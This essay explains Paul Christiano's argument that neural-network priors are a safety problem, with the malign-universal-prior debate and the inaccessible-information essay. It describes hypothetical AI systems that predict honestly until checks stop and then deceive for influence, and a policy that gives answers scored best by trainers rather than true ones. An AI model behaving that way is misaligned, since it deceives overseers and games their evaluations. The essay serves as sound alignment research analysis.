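# Paul Christiano's argument that the priors of neural networks are a safety problem

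## What a prior is, and why Christiano calls the neural network's prior wrong

"Better priors as a safety problem" is a short essay that Paul Christiano published in July 2020 on his Medium blog, AI Alignment, and on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. Christiano, then at OpenAI, works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He argues that anyone who fits a neural network to data implicitly relies on a prior, or set of starting assumptions, that is "wrong" in the sense that people would not endorse it on reflection. A learner with a poor prior is already known to need more data, but Christiano argues that the wrong prior is also a safety problem. He kept the essay short because he had made its two main arguments at greater length in "Inaccessible Information" and "What does the universal prior actually look like?",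 and he put his proposed remedy in a companion post, "Learning the prior".

### Two rules that fit the same numbers

A prior is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it has any data. For example, a learner might have to predict the number that follows 2, 4, 8. One hypothesis is that each number is double the last, which gives 16. Another is the formula n² − n + 2, which also produces 2, 4 and 8 but then gives 14. Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, so both probabilities are 1 and the weights don't change. A learner that started with 0.9 on doubling and 0.1 on the formula therefore gives 16 a probability of 0.9. If its starting weights had been reversed, it would give 14 that probability instead, and it would have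 handled the evidence just as correctly.

A neural network contains no such list of weighted hypotheses. It has many adjustable parameters, and training changes them until the network's outputs match the data. Many settings of the parameters would match the data equally well but give different outputs on new cases. The setting that training reaches depends on the architecture, the starting values and the training procedure. The tendency these factors give a network to fit some functions rather than others is called its inductive bias. It acts as a prior, and it is what Christiano means by the "neural net prior".

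How much a bad bias matters depends on where the test questions come from. If the training and test questions are IID (independent and identically distributed), each is a separate random draw from the same pool. A wrong bias then produces ordinary errors, which developers can measure on held-out examples and reduce with more data, much as a fourth number would settle the puzzle above. When test questions come from outside the pool, there may be no data available to correct the bias. If a model has learned from the past ten years and someone asks it about the next ten, the answer depends heavily on how its bias extrapolates.

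### What a universal prior guarantees

One might hope to escape the problem by choosing a prior so broad that it cannot go badly wrong. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is some constant c > 0 such that

$$P(x) > c\,Q(x) \quad \text{for all data } x.$$

The classic example is the prior P behind Solomonoff induction, which treats the data as the output of a random program, so shorter programs get more weight. For any computable prior Q, P gives every possible body of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Q gives it.

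That inequality caps the price of using P instead of Q. Suppose a predictor pays $\log_2(1/p)$ bits whenever it gave probability p to the symbol that then turned up. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give P(x), so their logarithms add, and the total payment for the whole sequence is $\log_2(1/P(x))$. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)} \;<\; \log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{c}.$$

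The constant c depends on Q but not on the data or how much of it there is, so the total log loss from predicting with P is at most $\log_2(1/c)$ bits higher than from predicting with Q. This is why Christiano can say that a universal prior is never too wrong, and that any two universal priors will agree given enough data.

The bound is much weaker with finite data. Suppose $\log_2(1/c)$ is 1,000 bits. Over a million yes-or-no observations, the extra loss averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation, which hardly matters. Over the first 500, the bound doesn't rule out even a learner that always gives both answers equal probability, because its total loss is only 500 bits. The bound also doesn't restrict which questions the losses fall on. A learner loses about 10 bits when it gives a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens, so it could make roughly a hundred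 such mistakes, all on the questions its users care about most, and stay within the bound.

### A language in which every character must be typed ten times

Two universal priors can also reach the same prediction in very different ways, and this matters more to Christiano than the size of the constant. He asks the reader to imagine a universal prior built on a wasteful programming language, in which a program does nothing interesting unless the programmer types each character ten times. He gives no figures, but suppose the best explanation of the data is a program that takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language. Written directly in the wasteful language, it takes 10,000. It is shorter to write an interpreter for the sensible language first, then write the program in that language. If the interpreter is 100 characters long before the repetition, it takes 1,000 after it, and the program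 takes another 1,000, for a total of 2,000.

With an alphabet of 32 characters, each extra character makes a random program 32 times less likely, a difference of 5 bits. The roundabout version is 8,000 characters shorter than the straightforward one, so it is 2^40,000 times as probable. For shorter programs, the straightforward version can be more probable. A program that takes 50 characters in the better language takes 500 when written directly and 1,050 when the interpreter is included. The two versions are equally long when the program takes about 111 characters in the better language. So the roundabout version is more probable when the thing to be explained is complicated compared with the machinery needed to set up a better language.

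Christiano uses the example to distinguish two ways a belief can appear inside a universal prior. In a direct specification, a program in the prior is itself the predictor that expresses the belief. In an indirect specification, the prior picks out a program that acts as a better prior, and that better prior produces the prediction. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between the two. The example also shows where the universality guarantee comes from. The wasteful prior is never much worse than the sensible one because it contains the sensible one, which takes 1,000 characters to specify, and this length is the constant in the inequality.

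Christiano describes people's own beliefs as the direct kind. We think the universe is lawful and simple, and we don't think of it as a hypothesis in the mind of some agent with a prediction problem to solve. He calls the usual universal priors wrong because they can predict well while relying on an inner prior that nobody chose, and their behavior on new questions then depends on that inner prior. This is harmless when the inner prior is just an interpreter, but Christiano worries that for realistic data the simplest better prior may be an agent with goals, as the next section discusses.

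### Why a shared handicap might still matter

Christiano raises an objection to his own argument. If neural networks are what works, people will use them to build both well-aligned and badly aligned systems, so a flawed prior would handicap both equally. He gives two answers. First, the mismatch may do more damage on some kinds of question than on others, and an AI trying to serve human interests needs to answer the harder ones, while an AI with simple goals may never need to. Second, agents inside a poor prior that use better priors may take control of it, so that it generalizes catastrophically and not just inefficiently.

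Christiano calls both problems huge obstructions in theory. He does not claim to know how bad either will be in practice, but he sees a reasonable chance that they will cause real trouble, and he thinks a solution that does not depend on lucky facts about future AI is worth having anyway.

The post argues from simplicity, meaning the length of the program that a universal prior has to find. Christiano's remarks on speed, meaning how much computation a program needs to run, come from a companion post. He works in the theoretical setting for convenience, and thinks the points apply equally well to deep networks because they too can represent a very broad class of hypotheses. His argument about neural networks depends heavily on that claim, yet a trained network is a finite object found by gradient descent, not derived from a sum over all programs.

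### How far network priors differ from ours

Researchers have since examined the biases of real networks, and the studies below look at truth tables, word order and strings of letters. They bear on the premise that a network's starting assumptions differ from the ones people would choose, but none of them measures danger.

The most detailed study of a network's prior as a whole is *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). It examines functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output, a problem small enough to study in full. There are 128 combinations of inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions. The team gave a ten-layer network random parameters a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequency of each function estimates its probability under the network's prior, before any training.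 The team measured a function's complexity by writing out its 128 outputs as a string and checking how far a standard compression method could shorten it.

Each simple function was far more likely than each complex one. The probability of a function f fell roughly as $2^{-K(f)}$, where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as $2^K$, which cancels this fall, so the network is about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another. If the probability fell even slightly more slowly, as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability at complexity K would grow as $2^{0.1K}$, and the network would mostly produce complex functions.

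Mingard and colleagues could test this because, with one common type of artificial neuron, a wider spread of starting parameters weakens the preference for simplicity. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias toward simplicity did well and those with a weaker bias did markedly worse, even though the weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. The team found the same pattern in larger networks trained on two standard sets of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, although these systems were too big for the full calculation.

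A prior that falls off as $2^{-K}$ is much like Solomonoff's, and Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring the link, which makes Christiano's step from universal priors to neural networks more plausible. But the bias they found is also helpful. It is a rough version of the preference for simple explanations that people profess, and it is a large part of why networks generalize at all. If the network's prior is wrong, the error is in which things it treats as simple. A table of 128 outputs is too small to reveal such an error, and much too small to hold a program that reasons.

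Language allows a more direct comparison between neural networks and people. Many linguists hold that humans are born with biases that rule out certain grammars, such as those with rules that count words instead of following phrase structure. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on versions of English scrambled to break such constraints. The model learned real English more efficiently, which suggests that its biases favor the same kinds of grammar as ours.

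In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026) repeated the experiment on a wider scale and found no such preference. They took nine languages, from Danish to Hebrew, and altered each in six ways: they shuffled the words by a fixed rule, swapped neighbouring words, exchanged the first and third words, reversed the sentence wholly or in part, or put a marker three words after every verb. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on each version and compared how quickly its predictions improved. The model learned the real language faster in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring words slowed learning in eight of the nine languages, but the model learned the real language faster than the fully reversed version in only two.

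This is the best evidence of the three for a mismatch with human learners, though it is not strong. Swapping two words in a sentence barely changes an average taken over all its words, so a near tie there is uninformative. Ziv and colleagues concede that their choice of training settings might have skewed the curves, and that the result may not hold for larger models. The inference also depends on the linguists' premise that such languages don't exist because of an inborn bias. Since two studies of the same small model conflict, the safest reading is that GPT-2 has at most a weak form of the human preference.

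If the default prior is poor, it may be possible to replace it. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They began with an explicit prior over artificial languages, which are sets of strings such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB. The prior favoured languages with short definitions. They then trained a network on this prior through a process called meta-learning. In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of the network practised on one language drawn from the prior, and they adjusted the original's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn faster. On 56 test languages, the resulting network performed nearly as well as a Bayesian program that searches for rules explicitly. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program.

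That factor of ten measures the need for large amounts of data that Christiano mentions, at least on a toy problem. The advantage nearly vanished when data was plentiful. After training on 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, the prepared network reached a perplexity of 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) McCoy and Griffiths note that this is expected when the training set is large and the test data comes from the same source, as in the IID case. They also found that the new bias had less predictable effects on English, which is very different from the artificial languages they had used to instil it.

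Other researchers doubt that the method transfers a prior at all. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, prepared networks on collections of languages weighted towards the simple or towards the complex, and found no real difference. Preparation on a single well-chosen language could help as much as preparation on 5,000. They argue that the network picks up useful parts, such as a counter, and support this by showing that a type of network that cannot count gains nothing. A 2026 paper by Well, Tarshish and colleagues, *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, objects that the method only chooses a good starting point, without changing the training objective. When they trained one of the published networks for longer, its errors on new strings rose. They also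 taught it the language in which some number of As precedes the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, with at most 16 As each, it ended strings correctly up to 38 As but failed on every longer string they tried, up to 1,000 As. A learner that had found the rule would get all of them right. The original score had counted only the 25 most frequent strings, most of them short, so the tenfold figure also needs some caution.

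This dispute matters for Christiano's remedy because he wants to deliberately give a system a better prior. On present evidence, researchers can make a network learn faster in a chosen domain, but it is doubtful that they can give it a stated set of beliefs by adjusting where training starts.

The networks in all these experiments started either from random parameters or from this kind of preparation on toy languages. A current language model comes to a new task after training on a vast amount of human writing, which changes its prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the theory that a network trained across many tasks learns to approximate Bayesian prediction, with the mix of training tasks as its prior. If that is a fair description of language models, the assumptions they apply to a new question are partly learned from people and may be much closer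 to ours than those of an untrained GPT-2. The wrong prior would then have its effect earlier, by influencing what the network learned from the human writing.

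## How a better prior can arise inside a worse one, and why it might be malign

Christiano's essay doesn't number the steps, but his argument for expecting an agent with goals inside a universal prior has five premises.

1. Drawing a random program is a poor way to form beliefs, even in a sensible programming language.
2. An agent with time to reason before it sees any data can arrive at a much better prior.
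3. Specifying such an agent can cost fewer bits than its better prior saves.
4. The simplest good priors are therefore goal-directed programs, which try to predict well.
5. Many different goals give an agent a reason to predict well until nobody can check its predictions, and no reason to continue after that.

A prior is called malign if its leading hypotheses include agents that make good predictions in order to influence whoever relies on them.

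### What an agent can work out in advance

Solomonoff induction gives data x the prior probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

in the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Here U is a computer that can run any program, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Running time doesn't appear in the formula, so a program that runs for a billion years counts as much as an equally long one that finishes in a second.

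Christiano thinks this formula spreads its weight badly, and his simplest example is "I think, therefore I am". When people consider what the world might be like, they look only at hypotheses that explain why they exist and under which their actions matter. Most programs don't describe such a world. Suppose that only one part in 2^30 of the prior's weight lies on programs that do. An agent that discards the rest can make each remaining program 2^30 times as probable, which saves 30 bits when it predicts a world like ours. It can also think about which ways of describing a world make sense, instead of accepting the prior's programming language. The program that contains the agent doesn't have to list these improvements, because the agent can find them by thinking. If the agent takes few bits to specify compared with the improbability of the data, Christiano expects the universal prior to reach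 the data through the agent, "or else in some even weirder way".

The argument is less secure in its step from a better prior to an agent with goals. An interpreter also supplies a better prior, and it has no goals. An agent that tries to predict well may be a compact way to get many improvements at once, but this doesn't show that every procedure without goals is longer.

If the shortest good predictor is an agent, it need not care about prediction for its own sake. An agent that wants almost anything from the people who use its predictions must first gain influence over them, which it does by predicting well. One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and later stops must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, replies that the program contains an agent that works out for itself when honesty stops being useful, so the change doesn't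 have to be written into the program.

### Forecasters in other universes

Christiano first made the argument in 2016 in "What does the universal prior actually look like?". He imagined someone in 2020 who feeds the universal prior the bits from a camera and makes economically important decisions on its predictions. One program that explains these bits simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. The laws of physics may take few bits to specify, but picking out one sensor on one planet takes many.

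Other programs simulate a different, simpler universe and read bits from some easily described place in it. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with only two to four internal states could contain a universe rich enough for life. If the machine runs long enough, intelligent inhabitants may spread through that universe and discover its physics. They could then realize that their behavior affects the universal prior, because the program that simulates their universe is one of the programs in the sum.

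Suppose the inhabitants of such a universe want influence in other universes. They look for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions, work out what data that person has, and write the same data wherever a short program would be likely to read it. Their universe then predicts the camera perfectly until they choose to write something false. In a later comment, Christiano described how they might write the data, using high-energy physics experiments, star-sized clumps of matter, or a quadrillion cameras. They would never find out whether it worked. They could even decide to try with a probability of only 1%, which would lower the weight of their hypothesis by less than 7 bits.

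Xu tried to estimate how many bytes it takes to describe such a universe, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows very simple rules. The rules take about 4 bytes in a suitable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life perhaps 8, and a rule for reading the output about 2. Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total, while any important use of the prior would involve roughly a million bytes of information. This suggests that an explanation involving agents could easily fit within that amount, but it doesn't show that such an explanation would outweigh the direct explanation of the same data.

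### The two description lengths

The important comparison is between the shortest direct explanation and the shortest one that goes through an agent. The figures below are only illustrative. Christiano picked the 1,000 and the 600 arbitrarily in discussion, and the other two are rough odds converted into bits. Both programs also need laws of physics and starting conditions, which the table omits on the assumption that they are the same length in both.

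| What the program must specify | Direct | Through agents |
|---|---|---|
| How to read bits from our camera | 1,000 | – |
| How to read bits from a place the inhabitants control | – | 600 |
| That they try to influence the prior (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 |
| That they imitate our camera, out of a quadrillion targets | – | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **660** |

On these figures, the route through agents is 340 bits shorter, so it has 2^340 times the weight. If our camera took only 650 bits to locate, the direct explanation would be 10 bits shorter and about a thousand times as probable. Which explanation gets more weight therefore depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody knows how to calculate. Christiano still expects the route through agents to be much shorter, because the inhabitants would build their signals to be easy for a short program to find, while nobody designed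 the camera with that in mind.

### Whether the inhabitants can control the output

A line-by-line reply to Christiano on the Alignment Forum argues that the inhabitants of a computation can't deliberately control its output. In the standard set-up, a Turing machine computes on one set of tapes and writes its output on another. The output has no effect on the computation, so the inhabitants never see it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0, so the inhabitants can't tell which action produces which bit.

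Christiano answered that they don't need to know. The same inhabitants exist in many machines with different output rules, and their actions affect all of these at once. If a machine decodes their signal wrongly, its output doesn't match the camera data and it drops out, so only the machines in which they guessed right keep their weight. The critic partly conceded that writing a particular string somewhere in the inhabitants' world would make it somewhat more likely to appear in the output.

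The critic's other objection is harder to answer. The inhabitants gain their advantage by concentrating on data that matter to decision-makers, but a program could do this without containing any agents that might betray anyone. It could search through possible universes for important predictions and weight its own forecasts accordingly. The critic estimated that specifying this program would take 30 bits. For the route through agents, the critic allowed 18 bits for inhabitants to evolve, 18 for the output not to start before they do, 40 for them to guess correctly about the output, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data and 5 for them to decide to deceive. The total is 96 bits, or 81 after the critic lowered the estimate for guessing the output from 40 to 25.

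Christiano replied that the inhabitants could always find something easier to specify than "an important prediction" and put their signal there. He also pointed out that the last two figures imply only about one civilization in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". They did not settle the disagreement. The critic's program is a good prior without goals, so if it is shorter, the fourth premise fails even though the first three hold.

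### A prior that nobody inside can compute

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether the inhabitants could know what to write. No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, however long it runs, so people in a computable universe can't use it. The inhabitants can only simulate people who use some computable substitute.

This causes two difficulties. First, if the substitute includes the inhabitants' own universe, then to simulate its users they must also simulate themselves, along with a great deal of irrelevant matter. The simulation always runs behind the original, so it reaches the moment they hope to influence only after that moment has passed. Second, anyone who wants practical forecasts will choose a substitute that favors fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it outputs anything is extremely slow, so the inhabitants can't influence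 the practical substitutes even though they can predict them. They can influence the universal prior, but they can't predict it well enough to use that influence.

One commenter replied that people often steer a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Nostalgebraist answered that approximation may change the result completely, because each approximate prior contains universes with still rougher approximations inside them. Nobody in the discussion had a mathematical model that could decide the question. The objection weakens the 2016 story more than it weakens the five premises, which require only a learned program that reasons better than the procedure that found it. Such a program doesn't have to predict anything uncomputable.

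### Simulations, and whether they matter in practice

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In his example, humans ask an honest and superintelligent oracle whether their president will look back with approval in ten years if they go to war with some aliens or give in to the aliens' demands. The oracle reasons that such an important moment happens once in reality but perhaps millions of times in simulations that need little compute. It concludes that the likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' and will show it an approving president only if it recommends surrender. It therefore predicts that surrender will turn out well, although the humans would have won the war. The simulators influence this oracle through the large number of simulations they run, rather than through short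 programs as in Christiano's argument.

Matolcsi thinks the main problem is that the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Far more depends on their choice if their world is real than if it is a brief simulation, so they should give the real case more weight than its probability alone would justify. This makes the manipulation less effective without removing the simulators from the oracle's beliefs. He also doubts that the problem will have practical consequences any time soon.

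Readers of "Better priors as a safety problem" also asked Christiano about simulations, because he had written that it seems absurd to conclude that the world is the dream of a rational agent. He replied that, ignoring complications with infinity, the vast majority of people like us are in simulations by a simple count, but that it's unclear under a more realistic weighting. He was rejecting only the inference that we should believe in simulators because they are more likely than reality to produce a realistic-looking world. He thought he should perhaps have left the subject out.

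*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) revises its author's earlier assumption that if Solomonoff induction assigns significant probability to being in a simulation, then we should too. Wyeth now thinks there is a reason for doing so that applies to Solomonoff induction but not to us. Solomonoff induction doesn't model itself as a computer inside the world it predicts, so its hypotheses must use bits to explain why its data come from a decision-maker's sensors rather than from, say, the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Simulators would only bother with decision-makers, so the hypothesis that simulators exist already provides much of that explanation and needs fewer extra bits.

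Wyeth quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Let K stand for the length of the shortest description, and suppose the real planet and the simulators' universe share the same laws of physics, P. Then the two hypotheses cost

$$K(P) + K(\text{our start}\mid P) + K(\text{our planet's location}),$$
$$K(P) + K(\text{their start}\mid P) + K(\text{the simulation's location}).$$

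The simulators' technology and plans add no bits to the description, because they develop from the starting conditions. Wei Dai concludes that if such civilizations are common enough and each runs a trillion simulations, the simulations greatly outweigh the real planet. Wyeth doubts that a trillion simulations should get a trillion times the weight of one. Picking one out of a trillion can take about 40 extra bits, which would cancel the gain.

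Wyeth also expects the threat to fade. Simulators must choose a moment to intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Someone who passes many of them without an intervention gradually learns that they are not in that kind of simulation, though this could take many years. The argument also requires the simulators' universe to be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain people who care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth finds no plain logical error in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. He isn't sure the question is relevant to alignment.

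### What an error bound allows

A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could run. It considers only programs up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. Its total loss exceeds that of any efficient predictor by at most that predictor's length in bits, which is a version of the usual guarantee for Solomonoff induction.

Another commenter objected that our universe takes far too long to simulate, so the time limit would exclude it as a hypothesis. The remaining programs would be shortcuts, and a likely shortcut is a more efficient learner with a prior of its own. The first commenter doubted this, because a learner that runs some program is rarely the shortest way to write that program. The reply was that even a moderately complex world can take more bits to describe than many learners.

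The guarantee can't resolve this because, like the universal prior's own bound, it limits only the total error. A bound of 1,000 bits would still allow fifty confident mistakes of 20 bits each. An agent could predict perfectly for years and save its mistakes for irreversible decisions, since it loses nothing by waiting. Each mistake would make it about a million times less probable relative to a rival that got the answer right, but an agent with the 340-bit lead in the table could make 17 of them before the rival caught up.

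### From random programs to trained networks

The part of the argument that might apply to neural networks is that training could find a program that reasons toward its own ends. No one expects a network to contain a simulated universe with its own physics. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for when a learned model is itself an optimizer, and asked what its objective would be. In a review under Xu's post, one commenter argues that even the attack from other universes could reach neural networks. This would require the AI to prefer simple explanations, state its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and reason well enough to estimate what simulators would want. Another commenter answered that a capable reasoner might distrust such speculative conclusions, much as people do.

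Some recent work tries to connect Solomonoff induction to neural networks mathematically. *Proof idea* (2025) proposes that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory, and that ordinary training approximates this with less compute. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an upper limit on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on networks that also holds when test questions come from a different source than the training data. This would be useful in the cases Christiano worries about, though it doesn't by itself determine which predictions will be wrong.

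The argument is weakest in the step from Bayesian learning to ordinary training. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff induction* objects that gradient descent is a very different algorithm because it searches locally. Solomonoff induction keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes, while a training run ends with one network, reached by many small adjustments. An agent could have the most weight in the ideal prior and still be unreachable by any series of small improvements. Training also adjusts a circuit of fixed size and running time, so it lacks the unlimited computation that lets hypotheses in the ideal prior simulate universes without penalty.

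The debate about malign priors has stayed theoretical. Wyeth's post is the newest of the ten ranked most relevant in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of the subject.

Christiano finds the argument about Solomonoff induction "pretty convincing" and regards the comparison of description lengths as a "blow-out" in the agents' favor. His main doubt is whether advanced civilizations would have any motive to interfere, and he accepts that the 2016 version of the argument would fail if none of them reasoned this way. His argument about neural networks doesn't depend on such civilizations. He expects that a system trained to answer questions in ordinary language could come to do so through a learned agent that reasons about how people use language.

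## Why a network may learn answers that look true instead of true answers

Christiano's second danger is that a network trained to answer questions may learn to give whichever answer its trainers will score highest. That answer is usually the true one when the trainers can check it, but otherwise it is only the one that looks true to them. This danger doesn't require a learned agent with goals of its own. Christiano made this argument in his June 2020 essay on inaccessible information.

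### What people can check

Christiano counts information as accessible if people can get it from a model through direct checking or transfer. In direct checking, someone compares the model's answer with the world at least once during training. For example, they can check a prediction of what Alice will say by waiting until she speaks. Transfer is possible because the simplest model that gives people the answers they can check may also give them some that they can't. For example, a model that learns to predict the next day by simulating physics might also predict the next year, because the same simulation can run for longer. Christiano doesn't trust transfer much, and he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. Information is inaccessible if people can't get it by either route or by combining them.

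Alice's thoughts probably fall into the second group. A model may represent them in great detail because they explain what she says. But describing them would take extra machinery, which the model doesn't need to predict her words. Christiano lists many similar pairs. People can check what their financial statement says more easily than how much money they really have, and they can tell whether an argument convinces them but not always whether it is correct.

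### Three models of Alice

Suppose the developers of M, the model that predicts only checkable facts, now want it to describe Alice's thoughts as well. They train it to reduce a loss L(x, y), which is lower when answer y to question x looks better to them. This loss depends on accuracy when the question is checkable, but otherwise it can only reward answers that are plausible and consistent with one another.

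M does badly on this loss because it produces no account of Alice's thoughts, true or false. Two extensions of M do well. The intended policy, M*, translates M's representation of her thoughts into words. The instrumental policy, which Christiano calls BAD, replaces the question with a different one: which answer will get the best score? The scores are themselves observable, so they are accessible information, and M can predict them. If $\hat{L}$ is M's prediction of the loss, then

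$$\text{BAD}(x) = \arg\min_y \hat{L}(x, y).$$

When these predictions are accurate, BAD gives the lowest-loss answer to every question, so

$$L(x, \text{BAD}(x)) \le L(x, M^*(x)) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

This holds for any loss the developers can compute. If they add more consistency checks, BAD minimizes the new loss. At best, they design L so that the true answer always scores best, and the two policies tie. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to them, M* scores worse than BAD. Secretly checking a random sample of answers doesn't help with inaccessible questions, because a question that someone can check even once is already accessible.

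The inequality depends on M predicting its trainers well. A weak model would give unconvincing false answers, and M* could outperform it. Christiano expects M* to lose this advantage by the time models reach human level. He doesn't want to rely on preventing a capable model from learning about its own training.

### Length against running time

When two policies tie on the loss, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and experiments have found that networks are biased toward simple functions. Christiano thinks BAD may be much simpler than M*, because BAD only requires describing a substitution, while M* requires new machinery to explain what M represents. If, for illustration, the substitution took 100 bits on top of M and the machinery took 1,000, a prior like Solomonoff's would give BAD 2^900 times the weight of M*.

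BAD is probably slower, though. It works out what is true and then what to say, while M* can report the truth as soon as it has it. One might therefore charge each program for its running time t as well as its length ℓ:

$$\text{score}(p) = \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p).$$

The logarithm is a natural choice, because trying every program of length ℓ for t steps takes about $2^{\ell} t$ steps. Suppose M* needs a million steps for an answer and BAD needs two million. The logarithms are about 20 and 21, so M* scores 1,020 and BAD scores 121, and BAD wins because its score is lower. Doubling the running time adds only one bit to a program's score. To lose its 900-bit advantage in length, BAD would have to run 2^900 times as long as M*, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

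A larger penalty for computation would reverse the result. At one bit per thousand steps, M* scores 2,000 and BAD scores 2,100, and the lower score wins. But this rule would also accept a program 1,000 bits longer if it took a million fewer steps, even when the shorter program captured the real pattern. At the extreme, it favors a huge table of memorized answers, which is quick to consult but useless for new questions. Christiano thinks a preference for simple models is too useful to give up, and that developers who chose the model needing the least computation would fall behind those who didn't. He still thinks favoring speed might help in combination with other methods.

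It is also unclear whether the model that does the least computation would be safe. Evan Hubinger, who worked on this question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, asked, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations, each of which runs once, so the smallest circuit for a task also does the least computation. Even a minimal circuit might do some learning internally, and what it learns could be deceptive. The search for small circuits might not be what causes that deception, in which case developers could try applying the same penalty on computation to whatever the circuit learns. Hubinger's later work describes a similar trade-off for models that hide goals of their own. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, which summarizes that work, deceptive models are simpler but slower than aligned ones, and a bias toward less computation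 would reduce performance too much.

### Why the handicap may fall on aligned systems

Inaccessible information is more than a missed opportunity because some AI systems can use it better than others. Christiano hopes that for any plan A an AI could use to gain influence for some arbitrary goal, there is an equally effective plan A* that serves people. But people can choose A* only if they can recognize it. If "A leads to many paperclips" is accessible and "A* leads to human flourishing" is not, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can use everything it has learned to pick a plan, while an AI that works for people can't.

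Christiano names three conditions under which this becomes a safety problem. First, people must care about inaccessible facts, as they do if they want Alice to be happy and not just to smile at a camera. Second, these facts must give a competitive advantage. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, showing different versions of a product to different customers and keeping the one that scores better on some easily measured quantity. The company would sacrifice everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, customers and regulators would turn against it, and it would make no research progress. Third, some AI systems must be able to use inaccessible facts to gain influence. That requires only that some long-term goal be accessible, such as total reward over the next fifty years, which a model might learn by extrapolating from total reward over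 the next fifty minutes. A dangerous AI could pursue almost any accessible long-term goal, whereas an AI that serves people needs one particular quantity to be accessible.

The second condition is the hardest to assess. Actual companies can't measure goodwill or the quality of their code very well either, and they manage by trusting experienced staff. People might use AI advisers the same way, as long as the advisers' judgment doesn't go too far beyond what people can check. Christiano doubts that this will last, but he says he doesn't know how bad the problem will be or how early it will arrive.

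### Flint's case for design

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint draws a broader conclusion from an imagined world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Someone trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts them accurately far into the future. Presumably the network has found something equivalent to the laws of motion, but nobody can read them off its weights. If the trainers reward it for short, plausible explanations, they will get such explanations whether or not they are true. A commenter doubted that the network had found the laws, because ancient astronomers predicted the sky without them. If the network also managed without the laws, even an accurate report of its contents wouldn't reveal them.

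Flint blames the way developers build such systems. They define a large space of possible models and search it for one that scores well on a measure they have chosen. He compares this to a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of all shapes and another sends back only a grade for each. Engineers design most products with some understanding of why the parts work. Flint thinks people need to look inside a model to know whether it is honest, and that researchers should rely more on design.

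Christiano replied that search currently does far better than design in AI. He hopes that AI systems will eventually become good enough designers to close the gap, but he is preparing in case they don't. Another commenter, who works on an AI architecture with a readable, hand-written learning algorithm, reported that the safety problems, including this one, remain very hard there. Once such a system has read a book, what it learned is as opaque as any trained network. This seems to seriously limit Flint's proposal, because the inaccessible information is in what the system learns, which nobody designed.

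### The diamond in the vault

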